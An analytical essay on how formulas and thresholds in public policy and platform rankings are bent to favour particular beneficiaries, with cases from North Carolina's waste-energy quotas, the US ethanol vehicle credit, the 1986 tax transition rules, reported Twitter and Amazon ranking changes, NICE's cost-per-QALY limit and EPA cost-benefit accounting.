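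Suppliers met the solar quota every year over the same period, although by 2018 it was as large as the pig-waste quota. They also met the general target every year, so the delays did not leave the state short of its renewable requirement. A committee with discretion kept the quotas from becoming very expensive, which an automatic rule could not have done.

But the quotas survived, and the legislature even made the poultry quota easier to fill. After the commission ruled that only electricity from a plant burning poultry waste counted towards it, not useful heat, the North Carolina General Assembly (2011) rewrote the quota to accept "an equivalent amount of energy". In 2023 it widened the general target to include nuclear and fusion power but kept both waste quotas. The commission's *Annual Report Regarding Long Range Needs for Expansion of Electric Generation Facilities* (2025) says only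 that the commission has modified and delayed the quotas "several times". In 2021 the legislature had repealed the requirement for a detailed annual report on the standard, which makes the recent record harder to follow.

### Are the waste quotas a captured objective?

Neither the law nor the commission's reports record who asked for the waste quotas in 2007, so the case for capture has to rest on the quotas' form and effects. Livestock companies and the owners of waste-to-energy plants clearly gain. Smithfield, the state's largest pork producer, works with the utility Duke Energy on biogas projects, according to Port City Daily's *Disaster recovery bill packs in hog waste biogas incentives, utility authority overhaul* (2024). Customers pay the extra cost through a small annual charge that few are likely to notice.

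The quota has public justifications beyond helping farmers. North Carolina raises about 9 million pigs and more than 500 million chickens and turkeys a year, according to Inside Climate News' *North Carolina's Bet on Biomass Energy Is Faltering, With Energy Targets Unmet*, and must dispose of their waste. In its 2011 act, the legislature argued that the poultry quota would destroy methane, attract investment and reduce the spreading of litter on fields, which pollutes rivers. A reserved market can also help a young technology through its expensive early years. In Daily Energy Insider's *Utilities securing energy from poultry waste in North Carolina*, the head of the company behind one poultry-waste plant credited the standard with $32 million of investment. He had an interest in defending the quota, but plausibly nobody would have financed the plant without one.

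Environmental groups dispute the benefits, saying that biogas production gives farms a reason to keep storing pig waste in open lagoons and increases ammonia pollution. If they are right, the quota makes part of the problem worse. Even if they are wrong, waste disposal does not explain why the quota rewards farms only for turning waste into energy. It would justify a payment for each tonne of waste treated safely, by any method. Under the quota, a cleaner treatment that generated no power would earn nothing.

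Equally deserving alternatives do not get the same treatment. The law accepts wave power, ocean currents and other animal waste as renewable sources, but it reserves no quota for them, however young the technology or serious the waste problem. But the quotas are open to any company that can turn pig or poultry waste into power, so they are much broader than a term for one road. They look like a real environmental policy that the legislature designed around two powerful local industries.

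### Extra pig-waste credits in a hurricane bill

In November 2024, Republican legislators unveiled Senate Bill 382, a 131-page bill on recovery from Hurricane Helene, an hour before the House debated it. The bill included a new credit for pig waste. According to Port City Daily, it also changed who appointed the state elections board and weakened the incoming attorney general.

The bill became law on 11 December. Its section on pig waste, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Additional credit for use of swine waste resources* (2024), applies to plants in "Tier 1" counties, the most economically distressed in the state, that use waste from North Carolina pigs. For eight years, such a plant receives two extra certificates for every one it earns, and for the next six years it receives one extra. A plant that generates 10,000 MWh a year would collect 360,000 certificates over the 14 years for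 140,000 MWh of power. No plant can receive more than 80,000 extra certificates a year, but in the first eight years a plant would reach that limit only if it generated 40,000 MWh in a year.

Suppliers can use the extra certificates to fill the pig-waste quota. If all their certificates came from plants with the triple credit, they could meet the 0.2% quota with pig-waste power equal to 0.067% of sales. That is slightly less than the law originally required for 2012. A spokesperson for the Southern Environmental Law Center called the provision "a fast-tracked way for monopoly utilities" to meet their obligations.

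While certificates are scarce, the bonus could still increase the amount of waste that farms process, because a plant earns three times as much from certificates per MWh and investors may build plants that would otherwise have lost money. Once suppliers have enough certificates, however, the bonus lets them stop at a third of the pig-waste power the quota would otherwise require. The bonus also goes to plants that were already running when the law took effect, where it can't have influenced the decision to build, though it may keep a struggling plant open.

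Rural income, the obvious defence of the credit, does not justify reserving it for pig waste. The North Carolina Sustainable Energy Association's *Senate Bill 382 Shifts NC Utilities Commission Control* describes the credit as encouragement for plants in distressed counties, but a solar farm or a poultry-waste plant in the same county receives no bonus, even if it brings in as many jobs and as much money. The extra credit therefore fails the comparison with alternatives more clearly than the original quota does. Its limits on location, duration and size reduce the potential cost, but they don't justify favouring pig waste either.

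### Fuel-economy credits for ethanol that drivers seldom bought

Federal fuel-economy rules resemble a portfolio standard. They set the average miles per gallon (mpg) that each manufacturer's cars must achieve, and the manufacturer decides how to reach it. In the Alternative Motor Fuels Act of 1988, Congress added a credit for flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on petrol or on E85, a blend of roughly 85% ethanol and 15% petrol. Drivers had no reason to buy such cars because few stations sold ethanol, and stations didn't sell it because few cars could use it. Supporters hoped the credit would end this stalemate.

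The credit entered the formula through two assumptions. A gallon of E85 counted as only 0.15 gallons of fuel, and every flexible-fuel vehicle counted as running on E85 for half its mileage. Consider a car that does 25 mpg on petrol and 15 mpg on E85. Its E85 rating becomes 15/0.15 = 100 mpg, and its official rating is

1/(0.5/25 + 0.5/100) = 40 mpg

On petrol, the car burns 4 gallons every 100 miles, but the formula counts 2.5. The factor of 0.15 is defensible if the aim is to save petrol, because it roughly matches the petrol in the blend, but the assumption about mileage was wrong. Federal agencies told Congress in 2002 that these vehicles used E85 less than 1% of the time.

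Congress let the credit raise a manufacturer's average by at most 1.2 mpg. A manufacturer that had to reach 27.5 mpg could therefore comply with cars that actually averaged 26.3 mpg, which burn about 4.6% more fuel. Over 12,000 miles, that is about 20 extra gallons per car.

Regulators wanted to know what it costs manufacturers to improve fuel economy, but manufacturers have good reason to exaggerate that cost, and outsiders can't easily observe it. The economists Soren Anderson and James Sallee realised that the credit could reveal it, because the cost of making a car able to burn ethanol was much better known, at about $100 to $200. In *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (2011), they reasoned that a manufacturer would shift towards the cheaper way of complying, either improving fuel economy or making more flexible-fuel cars until it reached the credit's limit. A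 manufacturer that used the credit without reaching the limit must therefore have found the two about equally expensive at the margin.

Raising a fleet's average from 27.5 to 28.5 mpg saves about 0.128 gallons per 100 miles for each car. Each flexible-fuel car like the one in the example lowers the official count by 1.5 gallons, so the manufacturer has to convert about 8.5% of its cars. At $100 to $200 per conversion, this costs $8.50 to $17 per car, averaged over the whole fleet. Using data on actual vehicles, Anderson and Sallee estimated that tightening the standard by 1 mpg would have cost manufacturers $9 to $27 per vehicle. The fine for missing the standard by 1 mpg was $55 per vehicle.

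Their method assumes that buyers wouldn't pay extra for a car that could use ethanol. It also measures the cost of a small improvement, and larger ones would probably cost more per mpg. But if the estimate is roughly right, manufacturers could have made up the missing 1.2 mpg by improving actual fuel economy, for about $11 to $32 per car. The credit saved them that modest amount, and drivers burned about 20 more gallons a year as a result.

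Manufacturers gained from the credit, and ethanol producers stood to gain if drivers started using the fuel. The stalemate over filling stations might justify a temporary bonus for making the cars, but it can't justify counting ethanol that nobody bought. A manufacturer that saved the same amount of petrol with a better engine got credit only for the petrol it actually saved. But the provision was open to every manufacturer, and Congress gave similar credits for some other fuels, so it favoured an industry more than any one firm.

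In 2007, Congress passed a law to phase out the credit. The law kept the limit at 1.2 mpg through model year 2014, then lowered it by 0.2 mpg a year until it reached zero in 2020. The long phase-out gave manufacturers time to adjust, but it also kept the credit in place for 18 years after the agencies reported that drivers hardly used ethanol.

### A multiplier for one account

A company can add a multiplier to its automated ranking system without a statute, a certificate or a public vote. In February 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter, now called X, had created one for its owner, Elon Musk. President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had received far more views than Musk's, and Musk demanded that engineers fix the problem. According to Platformer, they changed the ranking system so that his posts automatically passed its filters and had their scores multiplied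 by 1,000.

A post with that advantage can tie with another post that the system originally scored 1,000 times higher. Suppose the system gives a friend's photograph a score of 5 and a post by Musk a score of 0.01, because the user rarely reads him. The multiplier raises the score of Musk's post to 10, so it appears above the photograph.

Musk called the story bogus and blamed a disgruntled employee. He later said a review of six months of his likes and views showed that his posts had not been boosted above normal levels. Many users had complained that week that his posts were filling their feeds, which fits Platformer's account but does not establish the factor of 1,000. The report relied on people inside the company whom outsiders could not question.

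If Platformer was right, the multiplier fails all three tests. Musk alone gained from it. A belief that the system was hiding popular accounts would have justified a correction for all of them, but another author with as many followers received nothing. Owning the site may give Musk the right to change the formula, but the change would still be capture, because Twitter presented the feed as a selection of posts that would interest the user.

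People often confuse this report with a separate discovery. At the end of March 2023, Twitter published part of its ranking code, and readers found a label called "author_is_elon", next to labels for Democrats, Republicans and "power users". Engineers said the labels only tracked how each group's posts performed, so that staff could see whether a change to the system had affected any group. A label used this way adds nothing to a post's score, so it is not evidence for the multiplier, though it does show that staff paid special attention to how Musk's posts were doing. Twitter soon deleted the labels.

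Later releases of X's code don't establish what happened in February 2023. When X published a new version of its ranking code in January 2026, it said that engineers had removed every hand-made feature and now relied on a model that learns from users' behaviour. That would rule out a special factor for one author. But the release omitted the numerical weights, and outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. By contrast, anyone can calculate what North Carolina gives a pig-waste plant, because the multiplier is in the statute.

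## Disguised favours: general wording and proxy measures that fit one beneficiary

North Carolina's extra credit for pig waste openly favours the pig industry. A drafter who wants to hide a favour can instead write a general definition that only the intended beneficiary meets, or choose a proxy measure that sounds neutral but tends to rise when the beneficiary gains.

Hanson's legislators could use general wording or a proxy measure to get their road. They could add a bonus for any new road of 30 to 35 miles between a port and a town of fewer than 20,000 people, after checking that only their route fits. Or they could put a large weight on lorry traffic in coastal counties, which their road would increase more than any rival project would. Neither term mentions the road, but either would get it built if its weight were large enough.

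### Tax exceptions written for one company

Before 1986, an American business could subtract up to 10% of the cost of certain investments from its tax bill. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 abolished this investment tax credit. Some companies had already signed contracts expecting to receive it, so Congress added exceptions, called transition rules, to this and other changes in the Act. Senator Bob Packwood, who approved the rules as chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, said that people who had relied on the old law deserved a transition.

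Many of the rules described a single taxpayer without naming it. One protected any American corporation that did marine business in the US Virgin Islands, provided that it "was incorporated on March 31, 1983, in Delaware". In 1988, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the influential win billions in special tax breaks* identified the company as Bizcap, a Dallas firm. The newspaper matched other rules to their beneficiaries in the same way:

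| What the rule described | Who fitted it | Estimated tax saving |
|---|---|---|
| A partnership whose tax year began on 1 May 1986 and which made a capital gain by 29 May under an agreement dated 6 May | Bear Stearns, an investment bank | $8 million |
| Two new car-carrying ships, costing about $47 million, with transport contracts awarded in May 1986 | Central Gulf Lines, a shipping company | $8 million |
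| A port terminal and oil pipeline from the Los Angeles area to the area of Midland, Texas | Pacific & Texas Pipeline & Transportation | possibly about $500 million |

A provision awaiting a vote in 1988 would have saved a dead Texan's estate about $4 million. It described him by his county, his age and the date of his death.

No principle of taxation explains why a company incorporated on 31 March should pay less than one incorporated on 1 April. A tax law can use such a date to exclude everyone except the intended beneficiary, but the date can also reveal who that is, because incorporation dates are usually on public record.

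The Philadelphia Inquirer explained little about how its reporters traced particular companies. It said that methodically reading the tax code's more than three million words would uncover some special provisions but never all. The congressional tax committees had identified some beneficiaries, but their list contained mistakes and left out Bizcap. House members did not get even a partial list until after they had voted for the bill. When another senator asked Packwood who would benefit from a clause worth $22 million to certain dairy farmers, he said he had no idea.

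Congress estimated that about 650 transition rules would cost $10.6 billion, an average of roughly $16 million each. The newspaper projected that the cost could be two or three times as much. It didn't show its calculation, but it had reason to doubt the official figures. Congressional staff had estimated that one tax break would cost $300 million, then raised the estimate to $7 billion after the bill passed. The drafters had apparently meant to help a few wealthy people, but worded the provision so broadly that nearly all wealthy people could use it. Congress later narrowed the wording.

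A precisely described favour may still not work. The newspaper reported that the Virgin Islands rule had excused Bizcap from $5.1 million in back taxes. In *Bizcap, Inc. v. Olive*, a federal appeals court agreed that the exception covered Bizcap, but held that this left the company liable to the islands' own tax bureau for any year in which the bureau had sent its demand in time.

### Taxpayers in the same position

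Reliance on the old law was a good reason for transition rules. A company that orders a ship because of a tax credit has a fair complaint if Congress withdraws the credit before the ship is ready. Every company that made such a commitment has the same complaint, but Congress did not treat them alike. It gave tax breaks to the steel industry but not the copper industry, and to some trucking companies but not others. A few rules were fairly broad, such as one for certified alternative-energy plants that helped hundreds of investors.

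Some taxpayers who had received no relief sued. In *Apache Bend Apartments, Ltd. v. United States* (1992), three Fifth Circuit judges found that the exceptions had mostly gone to people for whom a member of Congress had requested one. They wrote that a general rule would have been much fairer but also far more expensive. The government's lawyers acknowledged that politics had played a significant role in the selection, and that a very few taxpayers had gained while the burden fell on the vast majority.

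The judges nonetheless upheld the rules. The full Fifth Circuit then reheard the case and held in 1993 that the taxpayers had no standing to sue.

### When an outsider fits the description

A drafter who uses general wording risks including someone other than the intended beneficiary. One transition rule preserved the investment tax credit for equipment and improvements in a company's leased "world headquarters". The company had to be the building's original tenant and have agreed to the lease before 26 September 1985. Congress wrote the rule for the securities firm Merrill Lynch, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Airborne Freight Corporation v. United States* (1998). The lawyer Keith Martin names a second intended beneficiary, Drexel Burnham Lambert, in *Courts denied ITCS to two more companies* (2001).

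The delivery company Airborne Freight met every condition and claimed the credit. The government asked the court to add further conditions, including one that the company must have agreed to rent the whole building. The judges refused to "confine the exception virtually to a class of one". They pointed out that Airborne had relied on the old law when it signed its lease, just as Merrill Lynch had.

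Wisco Industries, a metal-stamping firm in Wisconsin, was less successful. It had rented its offices from its chief executive since 1974 and had no affiliates. In *United States v. Kjellstrom* (1996), the Seventh Circuit judges reasoned that a company with only one headquarters does not have a "world headquarters" in the ordinary sense. But they also said the rule should help firms comparable to Merrill Lynch as well as Merrill Lynch itself.

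General wording can therefore do some good even when the motive is narrow. If Congress had named Merrill Lynch, Airborne would have had no claim. A careful drafter can prevent such claims by adding conditions. A second company is very unlikely to have two new car carriers that cost about $47 million and won their contracts in May 1986.

### Ten conditions for a triple energy credit

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Cleanfields Act of 2010* added another multiplier to the state's renewable portfolio standard. A biomass plant, which burns plant matter or waste, earns three certificates per MWh if it stands in a "cleanfields renewable energy demonstration park". The credit covers only the first 20 MW of capacity in all such parks together. A park has to meet ten conditions. For example, it must

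- cover at least 250 acres in one piece and border a body of water
- be a possible candidate for clean-up under federal pollution law, but not be on the federal list of priority sites
- contain an idle or underused factory that once employed at least 250 people
- have a plan for at least three renewable or alternative fuel facilities, one of them a biomass plant that runs mainly on processed refuse, such as yard waste and demolition debris.

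Many sites could meet any one of these conditions, but few could meet them all. If a state had 1,000 disused factories, and each of ten conditions eliminated half of those still eligible, only about one would remain, since 1,000/2¹⁰ is 0.98. In practice more would usually remain, because conditions overlap; a factory that employed 250 people, for example, is more likely than most to have a large site.

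The Act names no site and gives no count of the sites that qualified, so its text can't show whether legislators had one park in mind. The Secretary of State records a certificate for each approved park, so counting the certificates would show how many owners applied successfully. Somebody would have to check the state's old factories against all ten conditions to find out how many owners could have applied.

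The Act's stated aims were to create jobs, clean up former factories and diversify the energy supply. These aims explain some of the conditions, but not why the Act excludes a 200-acre site or one away from the water. It also excludes sites on the federal priority list, which may need cleaning up most, although there could be practical reasons to leave them out.

The Act also required suppliers to put the two extra certificates per MWh from these plants towards the poultry-waste quota first, even though the plants' main fuel was other refuse. In *Session Law 2011-279*, the legislature limited this use to the extra certificates from the first 10 MW. Running continuously for a year, 10 MW of capacity would still generate 87,600 MWh and earn 175,200 extra certificates, none of which would require any poultry waste. That is slightly more than the initial poultry quota of 170,000 MWh. At 90% of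 full output, the extra certificates would cover about 93% of that quota.

### Amazon's reported stand-ins for profit

In September 2019, Dana Mattioli of The Wall Street Journal reported, in *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products*, that Amazon had changed how its shop ranks search results to favour products that earned it more. People who had worked on the project told her that retail executives had asked for profit to count in the ranking. Engineers on the search team objected that search should find what customers want, and Amazon's lawyers rejected a direct profit term because it could cause trouble with competition regulators. The engineers then added variables that tracked profit instead.

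Amazon said the story was wrong and that it had not changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. It said that, like any shop, it considered the profitability of the products it featured, but that profitability was not a key factor in what customers saw.

The denial and the report could both be true if taken literally, because a ranking can favour profitable products without including profit among its criteria. But the sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the variables. If the report is right, the change was capture as defined here, because the retail side got a ranking that served its profits while customers still believed they were seeing the products most likely to suit them.

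### How much of the hidden aim a proxy delivers

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. It is 1 when they rise in perfect step and 0 when neither helps to predict the other in a straight-line fashion. Suppose the correlation between a proxy and profit is 0.8. Let R be a product's relevance to the search, P its profit and Z the proxy, each measured in standard deviations from its average (a standard deviation is a common measure of how widely values spread). The proxy can then be split into two parts:

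Z = 0.8P + 0.6E

E is the part of the proxy unrelated to profit, measured on the same scale. The squares of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1, which keeps the standard deviation of Z at 1.

If the engineers rank products by R + Z, the score is really

R + 0.8P + 0.6E

An inspector who searches the code for "profit" will find nothing, even though each extra standard deviation of profit raises a product's score by 0.8 on average. The increase would be 1 if the engineers had openly added profit to the score.

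Suppose that a page of results shows customers only the top tenth of products, and that products earn an average of £5 per sale, with a standard deviation of £2. Suppose also that R, P and E are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The top tenth of products by any score then average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean score. Their average profit is above the mean profit by 1.75 standard deviations times the correlation between the score and profit. That correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71, for R + P and 0.8/√2, or 0.57, for R + Z.

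| Ranking score | Average profit in the top tenth | Average relevance in the top tenth (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| R | £5.00 | 1.75 |
| R + P | £7.48 | 1.24 |
| R + Z | £6.99 | 1.24 |
| R + 1.89Z | £7.48 | 0.82 |

The proxy brings 80% of the extra profit that the open term would have brought, for the same loss of relevance. If the company insists on all of it, the engineers have to raise the proxy's weight to 1.89 (last row), and the results become much less relevant because the larger weight also amplifies E. In this example, customers would have been better off with the open term.

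That conclusion depends on E being worthless to customers. If the proxy were delivery speed, for instance, the part unrelated to profit might be what many customers wanted, and the term could be good even though it also made money.

Several weak proxies can together be as effective as a strong one. Suppose four variables each have a correlation of 0.6 with profit and have nothing else in common. Their sum has a correlation of 0.83 with profit. An inspector who examined the variables separately and rejected any with a correlation above 0.7 would approve all four.

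Searching for names can also raise a false alarm, as the "author_is_elon" label in Twitter's code did.

### Measuring the advantage from outside

*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) examines Amazon's search results instead of its code. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, the products Amazon showed them and each product's position. The researchers then compared Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, with products that had similar observable characteristics.

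Amazon's brands ranked higher, though they carried no advertising fee. Their advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sellers pay for when they sponsor a product.

The study measured an advantage for Amazon's own brands but cannot establish why they had it. If customers trust those brands for qualities the researchers could not observe, as they may, software that predicts purchases would rank them highly without any favouritism. The researchers also gathered their data after the change the Journal described, so they could not compare rankings before and after it. Nor did they have Amazon's profit on each product, which they would need to check whether the rankings also favoured outside sellers' products that earned Amazon a lot, as a profit proxy would.

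In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon under competition law. Among other things, they alleged that it biased search results towards its own products over ones it knew to be better. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in 2024 and scheduled the trial for February 2027. The 2024 ruling considered only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so it did not establish that Amazon had biased its search results.

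### What an inspector would have to examine

Checking the wording is still worthwhile, because an exact date or an odd combination of conditions is often the first clue. The inspector would then have to find out who gains. For a definition, this means counting the parties that meet it, as some legal tests do, and then removing the conditions one at a time to see who else would qualify. If dropping the waterfront condition from the Cleanfields Act let in ten more sites that were just as suitable for jobs and clean-up, the condition would have been excluding those sites without serving the Act's stated aims.

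To check a proxy, the inspector could run the same searches with and without the full set of new variables and see which products move up. In the example above, average profit in the top tenth would rise from £5.00 to £6.99 while relevance fell. Higher profit alone would prove little, since a variable that makes the company money may also help customers. A better test would be to show the two rankings to randomly chosen groups of customers and compare how often they find what they want, how often they return it and how much the company earns. If only the earnings improve, the company will struggle to justify the variables as a service to customers.

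These checks require information that the people who wrote the formula usually control. Only Amazon knows what it earns on each product. In 1988, the congressional tax committees would not say how many taxpayers in the same position as the transition rules' beneficiaries had received no relief.

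## Changing the answer without adding a term: thresholds, omissions and measurement

The Cleanfields Act and Amazon's reported use of stand-ins for profit both added terms to a formula, so an inspector would have something to find. A group can also change which option wins without adding a term, by getting officials to move a threshold, leave a harm out of the calculation, or alter the figures that go into it.

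People can also make any of these changes for honest reasons, which makes the changes harder to judge than a term added for one road. A pass mark has to be set somewhere, some harms are very difficult to price, and statisticians routinely correct their data.

### The price limit for a year of healthy life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service, the NHS, on which medicines are worth their price. The NHS must pay for those NICE recommends, normally within three months. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). It multiplies the time a patient spends in a state of health by that state's value, called a utility, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Four years at a utility of 0.5 make 2 QALYs.

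A committee then compares the new medicine with current care:

cost per QALY = extra cost / extra QALYs

For about twenty years, NICE normally required a medicine's cost to be below a limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025, it announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE, 2025). The government had agreed to the rise in a deal with the United States, which promised in return not to put tariffs on British medicines.

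The limit works as a weight. If λ is the limit, a medicine passes when

λ × extra QALYs − extra cost ≥ 0

Raising λ from £30,000 to £35,000 makes each QALY count for a sixth more against money, without adding a term. But the change covers only treatments that go through NICE's technology appraisals, and most of these treatments are new medicines. A QALY from a hip operation or a GP appointment gets no increase, although both compete with those treatments for the same budget.

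### One medicine under both limits

Suppose that patients on current care live for three years at a utility of 0.5, and a new medicine gives them a fourth year in the same state. It adds half a QALY. If it costs £16,500 more than current care, the cost per QALY is £33,000, so it fails under the old limit and passes under the new one. (NICE also discounts future costs and benefits, which this example ignores.)

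Whether the NHS should buy the medicine depends on what else it could do with the money. Health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained one QALY for roughly every £13,000 it spent at the margin. At that rate, the £16,500 needed to treat one patient would produce 1.27 QALYs elsewhere. Treating 1,000 patients would add 500 QALYs and displace about 1,270, a net loss of 770. On this estimate, even the bottom of the old range was too high.

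The higher limit can also raise the price of medicines that would have been approved anyway. Under the old limit, the company could charge at most £15,000 more than current care for its half a QALY. Under the new one it can charge £17,500 more, so a company that would have cut its price to meet the old limit can now keep the extra £2,500. Patients who take the medicine gain nothing from the higher price, and the NHS loses money that could have treated others.

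NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70, but that estimate leaves out the effect on the price of those 70. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) object in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that nobody had assessed either this effect or the health that patients elsewhere would lose.

NICE could already pay more for particular benefits. For severe conditions, its committees multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. A weight of 1.2 would raise the half QALY in the example to 0.6 and lower the cost to £27,500 per QALY, within the old limit. NICE chose those weights after a long review of its methods that involved the public, whereas the new limit came out of a trade negotiation.

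### The arguments over the rise

The old range had no strong justification. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) says that NICE adopted it in 2004 because it fitted the committees' past decisions and seemed a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. The department argued that elected ministers should set the threshold because it also affects investment and trade, which lie outside NICE's remit.

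*NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), largely accepts that argument. The OHE is a research organisation founded by the drug industry's trade association. It welcomed a formal way to change the limit, but asked whether any evidence supported the new figures and wanted ministers to state what they expected each change to achieve. Drug companies had meanwhile threatened to take investment out of Britain. If they meant it, ministers had to choose between some health and some jobs.

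Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that the limit should reflect what the NHS gives up. They cite an estimate that if the deal cost the NHS an extra £1 billion a year, the loss of other care would cause about 4,500 more deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs annually. That implies a cost of about £8,300 per QALY, but elsewhere they quote £13,000, which would put the loss at about 77,000 QALYs. Both costs per QALY fall within the range of £5,000 to £15,000 that The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* attributes to the University of York, so the size of the loss is uncertain by a factor of about three. But even at £15,000 per QALY, existing care is much better value than a medicine that costs £33,000 per QALY.

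Estimates of the deal's cost differ. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the government has budgeted for spending on branded medicines to rise by £3.3 billion over three years. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, suggested that the cost would be nearer £1 billion. Claxton expected the higher limit alone to cost about £5 billion a year eventually. The estimates differ partly because the deal also reduced the rebates that companies pay to the NHS, which is separate from the change to NICE's limit.

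### Who may now move the limit

Before 2026, only NICE's board could change the limit, and it had to justify any change by the effects on health and social care. Regulations that came into force on 24 March 2026 let ministers set the limit by direction. They also removed NICE's duty to consult on changes to its procedures that follow from such a direction.

The department's impact assessment gave no figure for any cost or benefit, so it did not show how the higher limit would affect patients. The department reasoned that the power would have no effect until a minister used it, and said that any use would go through the government's normal value-for-money checks. The same document gave the deal with the United States as an example of how ministers might use the power.

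In the consultation, 76% of the 203 respondents opposed dropping NICE's duty to consult, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026). Many feared political interference. Most of those who answered for a business wanted ministers' power to cover more than the limit. Some respondents also asked for ministers to control the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts when it arrives later. The government went ahead with its proposals but refused to widen the power, so NICE still controls the rest of its methods.

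### What has happened since

The early results are probably less good than they look. *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?*, by the consultants Andrews and Macaulay, found that 42.3% of appraisals ended in a recommendation in the three months after the change, compared with 33.0% in 2025. Both percentages are much lower than NICE's own figure of 91%, partly because the paper counts appraisals that ended when the manufacturer sent no evidence.

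But the rate had fallen to 23.3% in the months between the announcement and the change. Andrews and Macaulay suspect that manufacturers were holding back. NICE (2025) also said it would pause any appraisal that might pass under the new limit, then apply the extra £5,000 automatically, without another committee discussion. Approvals that would otherwise have been spread over several months could therefore have arrived together. The simple average of the two periods is 32.8%, almost exactly the rate for 2025. This is a good reason to wait for a full year of data, though with so few appraisals it doesn't show that the higher limit had no effect.

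The industry is more confident. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate by the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). The estimate counts people who may receive a new medicine, who are much easier to count than those who wait longer for an operation because the money was spent on medicines.

### A new scale for quality of life

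The government announced its support for a second change on the same day. NICE measures a patient's utility with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A "value set" converts the answers into one number, using the public's judgements of how bad each problem would be. The old value set relied on interviews from the 1990s. The new one draws on about 1,200 people questioned recently, and allows five levels of severity for each problem instead of three.

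OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* explains that the new set gives most patients a higher utility and brings the values closer together. Suppose the old set scored a patient at 0.50 before treatment and 0.70 after it, and the new set gives 0.62 and 0.75. A medicine that extends the patient's life by a year in the untreated state would now gain 0.62 QALYs instead of 0.50, while one that only relieves symptoms for a year would gain 0.13 instead of 0.20.

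NICE (2026) published tests of the new set on 39 past decisions. The last column of the table combines the results with the new limit to show the highest cost per QALY, measured on the old scale, at which a typical medicine of each kind would now pass. That figure used to be £30,000 for every kind.

| Kind of medicine | Median change in cost per QALY | Highest passing cost, on the old scale |
|---|---|---|
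| Cancer | −12.0% | about £39,800 |
| Other conditions, extends life | −8.8% | about £38,400 |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | +58.8% | about £22,000 |

Together, the two changes make the test easier for cancer medicines and harder for treatments for conditions such as migraine or psoriasis, even though ministers raised the limit. The last figure rests on only 11 results and could easily be wrong. NICE points out that these treatments usually add very few QALYs, so a small price cut can bring one back under the limit. It expects little effect on patients' access.

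The value set is probably an honest improvement in measurement. An independent team checked the data and the statistical model, and NICE had turned down an earlier version after a similar check found problems. The drug industry did not get everything it might have wanted. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on behalf of the ABPI that some medicines could become harder to obtain. Cancer medicines, which make up more than half of NICE's appraisals, gain, but that alone is weak evidence of influence. Suspicion would be more justified if independent researchers reanalysed the interviews and got very different values.

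The new scale still involves a choice of values. The interviewers asked people to imagine being ill themselves. OHE notes that when researchers instead ask how the NHS should set its priorities, many people would rather improve the quality of dying patients' lives than prolong them. The new scale tends to favour treatments that prolong life. NICE could defend using either question.

### Is the higher limit capture?

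Drug companies gain from the higher limit, and so do some patients. Ministers publicly justified the increase as a way to protect exports and investment, which explains why the limit rose but not why it rose by £5,000. Alternatives to drugs have not benefited in the same way. NICE has so far applied the increase only to technology appraisals, not to its clinical guidelines or its other programmes for devices and digital products. It had proposed applying the increase to all of these and was waiting for the government to decide.

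In the government's favour, it announced the change openly, and voters can hold it responsible. A country may reasonably give up some health for jobs or trade. In July 2026, the health department agreed economic growth goals with NICE, so the second purpose is now official, and serving industry may now be part of NICE's job.

However, a government that wants to support drug research can pay for it directly, where Parliament can see the price. Raising the limit instead hides the harm in longer waits and missed appointments. To judge whether the public got a fair exchange, we would need to compare the health lost with the tariffs avoided and the investment that would not have come without the deal. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite reporting that the deal rests on headline commitments, not binding agreements. Ministers were entitled to make this choice, but on that evidence they haven't shown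 that it was worth it. Because companies that stood to gain were pressing for it, it is reasonable to suspect capture.

### Leaving a harm out of the sum

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health gains from reducing ozone and fine particles, which it had done for decades. It made the change in its cost-benefit analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, which power stations and factories use to generate electricity. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form both ozone and fine particles, and the particles are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The agency continued to estimate what the rule would cost companies.

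In the old calculation, analysts estimated how far a rule would cut emissions and how much cleaner the air would become. They used studies of large populations to estimate how many deaths and illnesses the cleaner air would prevent, then multiplied the deaths avoided by the "value of a statistical life". That value is what people will pay for small reductions in risk, scaled up to one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million.

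Suppose a rule costs companies $20 million a year and prevents four deaths. If each death prevented is valued at $10 million, the rule's net benefit is $20 million. If the analysis puts no dollar value on health, the total becomes a loss of $20 million, although the text may still mention that pollution will fall. A rule that costs the same and prevents 40 deaths would show the same loss, so anyone who reads only the totals cannot tell the two rules apart.

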